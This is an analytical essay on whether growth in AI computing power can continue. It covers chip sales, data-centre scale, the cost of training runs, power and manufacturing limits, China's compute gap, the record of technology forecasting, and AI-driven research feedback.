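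*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says current technology is about 35 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit. Comparing the limit with the H100's 10^15 FLOP/s gives the same figure, although Lloyd's operations are changes to single bits, and a FLOP involves hundreds of them. To reach the limit, a computer would have to convert all its mass to energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Nobody knows how to build or control such a machine, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much chips will improve. Ordinary silicon is only two or three orders of magnitude from its own limit.

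## Growth by building more chips and data centres

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs grew far more slowly, by 62% a year even on the higher estimate. Most of the difference comes from developers buying many more chips than they did in 2020.

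### Spending times price-performance

The computing bought in a year is the money spent multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys. Their yearly growth factors therefore multiply too:

growth in computing bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI estimates both for each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Adding up the quarters gives the yearly figures below, in 2025 dollars.

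| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in computing bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 times | 1.23 times | 3.8 times |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 times | 1.91 times | 3.1 times |

Over 2024 and 2025, spending grew fivefold and computing power per dollar grew 2.4-fold, so the total computing power bought grew about 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about two thirds of this growth. In 2024 buyers tripled their spending, but the chips were only slightly better value than the year before. In 2025 spending grew more slowly, but buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips and got nearly twice as much computing power for each dollar.

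The identity also gives a current rate for spending. The computing sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and price-performance by 1.49, so

growth in spending = 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.7 times a year

The quarterly spending figures from early 2024 to late 2025 give 1.8, which is close. The match is not exact, partly because the two growth rates use different measures of computing. The factor of 2.5 is measured in 8-bit operations, while price-performance is measured in bit-operations, which also take into account a chip's speed on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's GB300 is equivalent to nearly four H100s in bit-operations but only about 2.5 in 8-bit operations. Measured in 8-bit operations, the computing power sold in 2025 grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI, rather than the 3.1-fold shown in the table.

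### Counting the world's AI chips

Most chip companies do not publish how many AI chips they sell, so researchers estimate the number from company accounts. Nvidia reported $115.3 billion of data-centre revenue for the year to January 2025, of which $102.3 billion came from computing products. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this computing revenue was for hardware, and uses the prices of the various chips to estimate how many Nvidia sold.

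Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to "H100 equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

Epoch AI's estimates are fairly precise for Nvidia. It puts sales of the H100 and the similar H200 at 791,000 for the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. Its figures for Huawei are much less certain, and according to the dataset's notes, the ranges should not be taken too literally. All these figures are for peak speeds and for chips sold, some of which are not yet installed in a data centre.

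The quarterly additions grow at a different rate from the installed total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. The total had tripled during 2025, so about 5 million were in place at the start of that year and buyers added 10 million. If additions grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the next two years look like this:

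| Year | Added | Total at end of year | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 million | 15 million | 3 times |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million | 2.7 times |
| 2027 | 62.5 million | 102.5 million | 2.6 times |

The total's growth gradually approaches 2.5 times a year. It started higher because sales surged in 2023, when the existing stock was small. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the latest growth as 2.6 times in a year, which fits this pattern. The same page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so newer chips seem to be better at this work than their 8-bit speeds suggest.

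Additions are growing far more slowly than the sixfold rate of 2023, but it is less clear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Shipments of Google's chips doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

### The largest data centre

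The computing power of the largest single site has grown faster than the world total. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI follows construction through satellite images and building permits, and estimates how many chips each site holds.

| Date | Largest data centre | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
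| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The record for electric power at one site has doubled only every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. Computing power at the largest sites has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, so computing per watt has risen about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI finds for chips. The largest sites have therefore grown mainly by using more electricity, and the rest of the growth came from more efficient chips.

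A record for one site is a poor guide to the world total, because it also rises when owners put more of their chips in one place. The projected records rise from 1.1 million to 3.7 million H100 equivalents in 18 months, a slower pace that doubles about every ten months instead of seven. The projection could change, since developers have built the biggest sites in under two years and might still start a larger one in time for 2028.

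### The cost of the largest training run

Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the world's supply of AI chips, because leading developers still use only part of the supply and have been taking a larger share. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing grew about fourfold a year. More recently, spending on computing has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Multiplying these rates by 1.49 for the yearly improvement in price-performance gives growth in computing of about 4.5-fold and sixfold, compared with fivefold growth in training compute. However, the companies also need computing to serve users and run experiments.

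The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so the record rose about 1,600-fold in five years, or 4.4-fold a year. If it grew fivefold a year for another year and a half, it would exceed 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. No developer has announced a run of that size. Growth may have slowed, or a developer may not have disclosed such a run, since developers seldom publish these figures.

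We estimate that the Grok 4 run cost roughly $500 million, not counting electricity and staff. We assume that an H100 achieves 40% of its 10^15 FLOP/s and remains useful for training leading models for 3.9 years, the median that Epoch AI found for recent chips. One chip then does about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in its useful life, so the run used the equivalent of about 10,000 chips' full useful lives. We price each chip at $50,000, including the building, because the Amazon data centre in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses cost about $35 billion for 700,000 H100 equivalents.

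A trillion dollars is 2,000 times as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, and the wait is

ln(2,000) / ln(3.4) = 6.2 years

which means late 2031. The table shows how much the date depends on the growth rates. The first and third rows use the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The last assumes that training compute grows only as fast as sales of AI chips.

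| Growth in training compute | Growth in price-performance | Growth in cost | First trillion-dollar run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.36 times | 4.4 times | 2030 |
| 5 times | 1.49 times | 3.4 times | 2031 |
| 4 times | 1.66 times | 2.4 times | 2034 |
| 2.5 times | 1.49 times | 1.7 times | 2040 |

The middle of this range agrees with Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, which mentions projections of hundred-billion-dollar training runs for 2030.

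Developers have to buy the hardware before a training run starts, and it costs far more than the run itself because a three-month run uses only about a sixteenth of the chips' useful life. Training Grok 4 would have occupied about 160,000 H100s for three months, and at $50,000 each the chips would have cost $8 billion. At the same growth rate, the hardware for the largest run would cost $1 trillion by mid-2029. A run that itself cost $1 trillion would need about $16 trillion of hardware, roughly half of US annual output.

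There would also be too few chips. Those 160,000 H100s were nearly 2% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the world total grows 2.5-fold, the share needed for the largest run doubles every year and reaches 100% in about 2031. Growth in training compute must slow to the growth rate of the world total by then, and probably earlier, since companies also need chips to earn money from their models. Longer runs could postpone this a little.

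### Capital

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Growth in that total therefore depends heavily on their budgets.

For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, as Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). These plans total up to about $740 billion, some of it for things other than AI. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their spending is growing by a factor of about 1.8 in a year, close to the rate for AI chips alone.

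Until recently, these companies could pay for new data centres out of the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. Beyond that point, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Suppose spending and cash flow are equal now, and spending grows by a factor of 1.7 a year while cash flow grows by a factor of 1.2. After two years, spending is about twice the cash flow, and about half of the money has to come from these other sources.

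Investors may well provide the money for a while. In a case study of Anthropic written for Epoch AI in August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of leading developers' computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. But the whole industry cannot grow this fast the way a young company can, by taking a larger share of the available investment.

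The size of the economy sets a looser limit. Investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of US output to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. If this investment keeps growing by a factor of 1.7 a year and the economy grows by 2% a year, it will reach 10% of output in about 2030. Moore extrapolated the growth of chip revenue in the same way, but that growth slowed long before revenue reached such a share. AI might justify a larger share if it raises output enough, but spending cannot grow this much faster than the economy for long.

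### Electric power

In January 2026, the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks would together have drawn more than 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

If computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and energy efficiency by 1.4, the power needed grows by a factor of 1.8 a year. Epoch AI reaches a similar result from prices. Computing per watt has improved about as fast as computing per dollar, so a dollar's worth of chips still draws roughly the same power, and power use grows in line with spending. After five years of growth at 1.8 times a year, the chips would need about 180 gigawatts, more than a third of average electricity use in the United States today.

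The main difficulty with electricity is getting enough of it to one place on time, rather than its price. Five years of power for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip, so paying double for electricity would add little to a developer's total cost. A large data centre goes from empty land to operation in under two years, and a developer earns nothing from chips that arrive before the power does.

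A developer can avoid part of this problem by spreading chips over several sites, but splitting one training run across them requires more communication. Countries with spare generating capacity should have an advantage. China has plenty of electricity, so its data centres are a test of how much that advantage matters.

### Abundant power without enough chips

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has built one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The data centre has only about 7% as much computing power as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

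The two researchers had to estimate Horinger's computing power from the outside. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers inside could use. Vapour over the cooling towers and blurred colours on the fans suggested which buildings were running. They then estimated which chips Huawei would have had available when each building opened, assuming four months between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, which would give Horinger 3% to 12% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

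Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power used by the data centre's computers at 170 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) gives 946 megawatts for Colossus 2.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts | 5.6 |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,200 | 2.5 |
| H100 equivalents | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 14 |

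Huawei could close the first part of the gap by building more, since China has the electricity. The second part comes from less efficient chips. To match Colossus 2 with its present chips, Horinger would need about 2.4 gigawatts, well over twice what Colossus 2 uses.

The larger obstacle is a shortage of chips. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million 910Cs, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. In the wider Horinger area, about a quarter of the server racks are reportedly empty. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. US export controls keep Huawei from using TSMC's factories and from buying the best memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China could supply to it in 2028, Huawei's output would reach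 only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Smuggling of finished chips is further evidence of the shortage. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the true figure could be more than double or less than half that.

New Chinese sites face the same limit. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100 equivalents, somewhat more than Horinger, which is in the same region. The AI developer DeepSeek is building another site there that could eventually use about a gigawatt. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, but the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so that many would provide about 80,000 H100 equivalents, no more than Horinger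 has now.

### Packaging and factories

American developers can buy better chips, but they also can't get as many as they want. TSMC, which makes nearly all of these chips, depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. TSMC must then join the processors to high-bandwidth memory on a base with thousands of very fine connections. This step, called advanced packaging, needs its own factories.

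Packaging and memory, not the supply of processors, limited chip production in 2025, according to a March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. How long a shortage lasts depends partly on its cause. Manufacturers can expand packaging faster than processor production because it needs much less precise equipment. Memory has remained scarce in 2026.

Processors could become the limit next. AI chips brought in about a third of TSMC's revenue by mid-2026, as Morgan (2026) reports in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*. Up to now, AI companies have been able to grow partly by outbidding the makers of phones and other products for space in existing factories. If AI chips took over all of TSMC's production, its output of them could triple. At growth of 1.7 times a year, that would last about two years:

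ln(3) / ln(1.7) = 2.1 years

The real margin is smaller because many of TSMC's older factories cannot make advanced chips. Once that margin is used up, AI chip production could grow only as fast as TSMC and its rivals add factories, apart from gains from better chips. New factories take longer to build than data centres. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. The number of chips available in 2029 therefore depends largely on what manufacturers decide to build now.

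In a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome each of the possible obstacles it examined to continued growth in training compute until 2030. That is plausible for any one obstacle, but money, power, memory and factories all have to expand together, and the supply chain grows only as fast as its slowest part. Companies may also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

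## Whether growth will last long enough to matter for machine intelligence

Growth in computing power will last long enough if computing power reaches the level machine intelligence needs before growth slows down. Nobody knows what that level is, because it depends on which abilities count and on methods researchers have not found yet. Nobody knows how much computing power will be available either. Ordinary silicon may be able to do about 200 times as much computation per joule as an H100, and budgets probably can't keep growing at their present rate much beyond 2030, but both limits are rough estimates.

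Growth has already lasted long enough for many kinds of reasoning. AI systems in 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and physics, whereas Moravec projected that machines would reason like people only in the 2030s. It is less clear whether, and how soon, computing will grow enough to give machines the abilities they still lack, such as doing physical work reliably.

### Warnings that progress was about to end

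In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips could not improve much further. Moravec lists their reasons. The finest details on a chip measured about 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Each component contained so few impurity atoms that random variation would soon make most components faulty. Wires were close enough to interfere with each other, and chips would soon produce too much heat and need too many external connections.

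Manufacturers solved these problems with shorter-wavelength light, a more precise way of adding impurities, lower voltages and better insulators. According to Moravec, many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting established processes and had barely noticed them.

In 1996, newspapers and scientific magazines again suggested that progress might end in about a decade. They argued that a new factory cost nearly a billion dollars, chip details were approaching 0.1 micrometres, and electrons would soon tunnel out of the transistors. Moravec replied that cheaper factories could make the same chips in smaller quantities, though at a higher cost per chip. He thought factories were expensive because the market had become so large and competitive.

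The 1996 warnings were partly right. Transistor counts kept rising, but clock speeds levelled off at the 90-nanometre generation, close to the size given in those articles. The 2011 warning that multicore growth might end by 2014 failed more completely. This record is a good reason to doubt predicted dates for the end of all progress, but a much weaker reason to expect any particular measure, such as clock speed or cost per transistor, to keep improving at its old rate.

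### How well technology trends predict themselves

A few famous failures don't show how reliable extrapolation is in general. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested extrapolation on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For each past year, they fitted six formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened next.

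One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Another was Wright's law, or the learning curve, in which cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Another formula combined both laws and fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so bad that the group dropped it.

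The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially, as it did for transistors. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law overestimates progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. The data therefore can't show clearly whether chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate if sales stopped growing.

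Errors grow with the length of the forecast. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth with a simple model, a random walk with drift:

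ln(cost this year) = ln(cost last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A bad year is not made up later, so shocks accumulate. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, then, apart from a small correction for short records,

average squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

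The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, which throws the forecast off in proportion to τ, so the squared term grows as τ².

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. Errors grew with the forecast horizon τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because one year's shock tends to continue into the next. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

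For transistors, they had 38 years of data, with a drift of −0.50 a year and a K of 0.24. With their correction for shocks that continue, the model gives these errors:

| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error | Error as a delay or advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 150-fold | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 6.1 | 3.6 years |

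At this rate of progress, even an error of a factor of six moves a forecast date by less than four years. This is the best statistical support for forecasts like Moravec's.

The model assumes that the drift stays the same, but for transistors it seems to have changed. The price per transistor fell only 2.5-fold in the nine years between Nvidia's P100 and GB300. The old drift predicts a 90-fold fall, with a typical error of a factor of 2.9, so the actual fall was more than three standard deviations smaller than predicted. Nvidia's margin and the cost of memory explain part of this 36-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

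The choice of technologies also makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

### Each doubling takes more research

Even a steady trend may have required more and more research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

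They estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing by the average pay of male college graduates. The main difficulty is deciding how much of the research at a company like IBM or Samsung concerned chips. They used the share of its patents that were for chips, and the number of researchers grew by a factor of between 8 and 26, depending on the method of counting. Counting Intel alone would give a factor of 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

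Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard. Chips had become tens of millions of times denser, so it is not surprising that the next doubling took many more people than the first. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 is a gain of about 3 million times. Each researcher in 2014 therefore added about 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip in a year as one in 1971. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it doesn't help a forecaster whose prediction depends on continued doubling.

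A simple calculation shows how much depends on rising effort. Suppose that the difficulty of the next doubling depends only on how dense chips already are, and that the number of researchers stops growing. If it previously had to grow at a rate r to keep the doubling time at two years, then t years later

doubling time = 2 · (1 + r·t) years

Freezing research would slow progress considerably but not stop it. With r at 6.8%, the doubling time would be about 3.4 years after a decade, and density would rise 14-fold in that decade instead of 32-fold.

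The number of researchers the industry needs grows 6.8% a year, which means it roughly quadruples every 20 years. The boom in AI chips can currently pay for that growth. If sales stopped growing, companies would have less reason to keep hiring, and slower research would weaken sales further.

### Better methods in place of better chips

Developers can also get more from the chips they have through algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. This progress is fast, but estimates of its rate vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates, most of which appear in the table. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage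 of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Pretraining a small model | 1.5 times |
| Pretraining a model as large as the leading ones | 2.5 times |
| Reaching the pretraining performance of GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 times |
| Pretraining, from a survey of published models | 3 times |
| All stages, from the length of tasks that models can do | 3.5 times |
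| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10 times |

The estimate of 3.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37, so the disagreement may be mostly noise. If better methods triple what a fixed amount of computing can do each year, they double it about every eight months, much faster than chips improve.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that better methods depend on growth in computing. If they did not, AI could keep improving rapidly with no new chips. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most of the innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two each, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

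One change, the replacement of LSTM networks with Transformers after 2017, had an effect that grew with scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. An LSTM needed eight times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the largest models of 2023 and could explain a gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which save more at larger scale. Most of this gain would not have appeared if computing had stopped growing in 2017. However, the extrapolation is very long, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

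Researchers also need computing to find new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. With less computing, researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, so progress may not require as much computing as they have used. An attempt to measure how well extra researchers can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

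### When AI speeds up research

AI systems can do some of the research themselves, which might offset a slowdown in hardware or in hiring. Amdahl's law limits the benefit. Suppose that AI makes 90% of research time ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then speeds up by

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) = 1/0.19 = 5.3 times

and the remaining tenth of the work now takes more than half of the time. The table shows what happens if AI becomes faster, or can do more of the work.

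| Share of research time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI progress with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing. Progress raises both capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the work it does per unit of computing. In this model, large gains require both, because the tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall gain if only efficiency improves, and the same computing has to cover more tasks if only capability improves.

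Amdahl's law is stricter than Tadepalli's model because it assumes that every task has to be done in a fixed amount. Researchers can partly make up for less of one task with more of another, for example by running many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when no such exchange is possible. If AI does a share α of the tasks in no time, research can speed up by at most

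(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With α = 0.9 and σ = 0, the limit is 10, as in Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, it is about 370. A modest amount of flexibility therefore raises the limit about 37-fold, but nobody has measured σ well for AI research.

Progress speeds itself up only if each round of research makes the next round easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of all the research done so far produces 1.07 doublings of the work done per unit of computing (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Any value above 1 is enough for progress to speed itself up. The figure for capability is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). When he drew values at random from these ranges, progress became self-sustaining in 49% of cases. The rate of efficiency progress, one of the quantities on which existing estimates disagree most, accounted for 45% of the uncertainty.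 Tadepalli counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing for experiments or training would make self-sustaining progress less likely.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where each additional point takes about 15% more effective compute. In their model, the feedback sustains itself if one point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From what AI companies' engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but apparently rising. Technical workers in one survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for its Claude Mythos Preview model.

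Feedback below the threshold still matters while computing is growing. If each improvement leads to a further one 0.09/0.15 = 0.6 times as large, the total effect is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times

the original improvement.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback now, while Tadepalli estimates where it leads if recent trends continue. Both estimates depend on figures that AI companies could supply but mostly don't, such as how much of their computing goes to AI agents doing research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

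Feedback on chips is slower because design is only part of the work. Suppose a new generation takes two years to design and its factory takes three years to build and adjust. Making design ten times faster would cut the total from 5 years to 3.2, a speedup of 1.6. AI may also help engineers run factories and find better materials, but construction and physical tests take time however good the plans are. Tadepalli leaves hardware out of his feedback loop for this reason.

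### Forecasts with slower growth in computing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's abilities. They measured those abilities by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

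Their model has two main assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, and the search for better methods depends on computing for experiments, not on the number of researchers. Since time horizons and computing both grew at constant rates, it follows that

future growth in time horizon = future growth in computing × (past growth in time horizon / past growth in computing)

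with each growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If growth in computing halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

One projection of the slowdown is based on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which computing power grows more slowly after about 2028. Models then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If they have to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, they reach the same milestone seven years later than they would have without the slowdown. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it happens at the slower rate. If growth falls to half its old rate when a milestone is three years away, reaching it takes six years.

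Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which only the amount of computing varied. Time horizons rose with computing in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, but the line flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, the slowdown in computing growth would delay a time horizon of one week by seven years instead of two. Including the contribution of human researchers makes little difference, since halving the growth in computing would still reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

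The forecast's dates already look too late. Tadepalli reports that time horizons have since doubled every four to seven months, and growth in computing has not yet slowed as the forecast assumed. The proportional rule may still be right, but it leaves out AI researchers by assumption, so it is not evidence that they won't matter.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that more capable AI speeds up research directly. It models progress from a system that can automate coding to one that surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. With the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast with the final system as with the first. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

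If computing stops growing at the start, the same equations give about 32 months instead of 18. A hardware freeze therefore adds about 14 months in this model, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model it eventually stops progress altogether. Evidence on how far AI can replace experiments would do more to resolve this disagreement than better chip forecasts.

### Two paths to 2035

Extending past trends to 2035 gives amounts of computing that nobody could pay for. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from spending and 3-fold from better methods, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth a year. World spending on AI chips would be about $330 billion in 2026 if it grew 1.7-fold from the year before. If it then grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed $1,000 trillion in 2035.

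*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* has three scenarios for the largest training run in 2035, at about 10^31.4, 10^32.1 and 10^35.5 FLOP. Even the lowest assumes growth of 3.5 times a year for nine years. Scaled from the price of the Grok 4 run, with price-performance improving by 32% to 49% a year, its hardware would cost $7 trillion to $25 trillion. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated that delays between GPUs limit a three-month run to slightly less compute than this scenario requires.

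Two slower paths are more useful. In one, spending rises 30% a year, from $330 billion in 2026 to about $3.5 trillion in 2035. In the other, it stays at $330 billion a year. In both, a dollar buys 32% more computing each year.

The effect of better methods depends on whether improving them requires growth in computing. The table shows the two extremes. In the first, better methods continue to multiply the effect of computing threefold a year on both paths. In the second, methods improve at 0.95 times the growth rate of computing, a figure for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite. The last row of each group compares the result with the recent growth in effective compute, 10.7-fold a year.

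| Growth from 2026 to 2035 | Spending up 30% a year | Spending flat |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bought in a year | 130 times | 12 times |
| **Methods improve independently** | | |
| Gain from better methods | 20,000 times | 20,000 times |
| Effective compute | 2.5 million times | 240,000 times |
| Equivalent at the recent pace | 6.2 years | 5.2 years |
| **Methods depend on computing** | | |
| Gain from better methods | 100 times | 11 times |
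| Effective compute | 13,000 times | 130 times |
| Equivalent at the recent pace | 4.0 years | 2.1 years |

Flat spending reduces progress by only one year out of about six if methods improve independently of computing, and by nearly half of a smaller total if they depend on it. The assumption about methods matters more than the choice of spending path. On the flat path, it changes effective compute by a factor of about 1,800, while the difference in spending changes the amount of computing bought by a factor of 11.

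Flat spending could also slow the improvement in chips, an effect the table doesn't include. If the price of computing follows Wright's law, recent growth rates imply that it falls by about 18% each time cumulative production doubles. With flat spending, a dollar in 2035 would then buy only about twice as much computing as in 2026, instead of 12 times as much.

The table also ignores feedback from AI research, which would work in the other direction. This feedback would probably help most on the flat path if new methods mainly needed ideas and programming. If they mainly needed large experiments, AI researchers would have to wait for the same scarce chips as human researchers.
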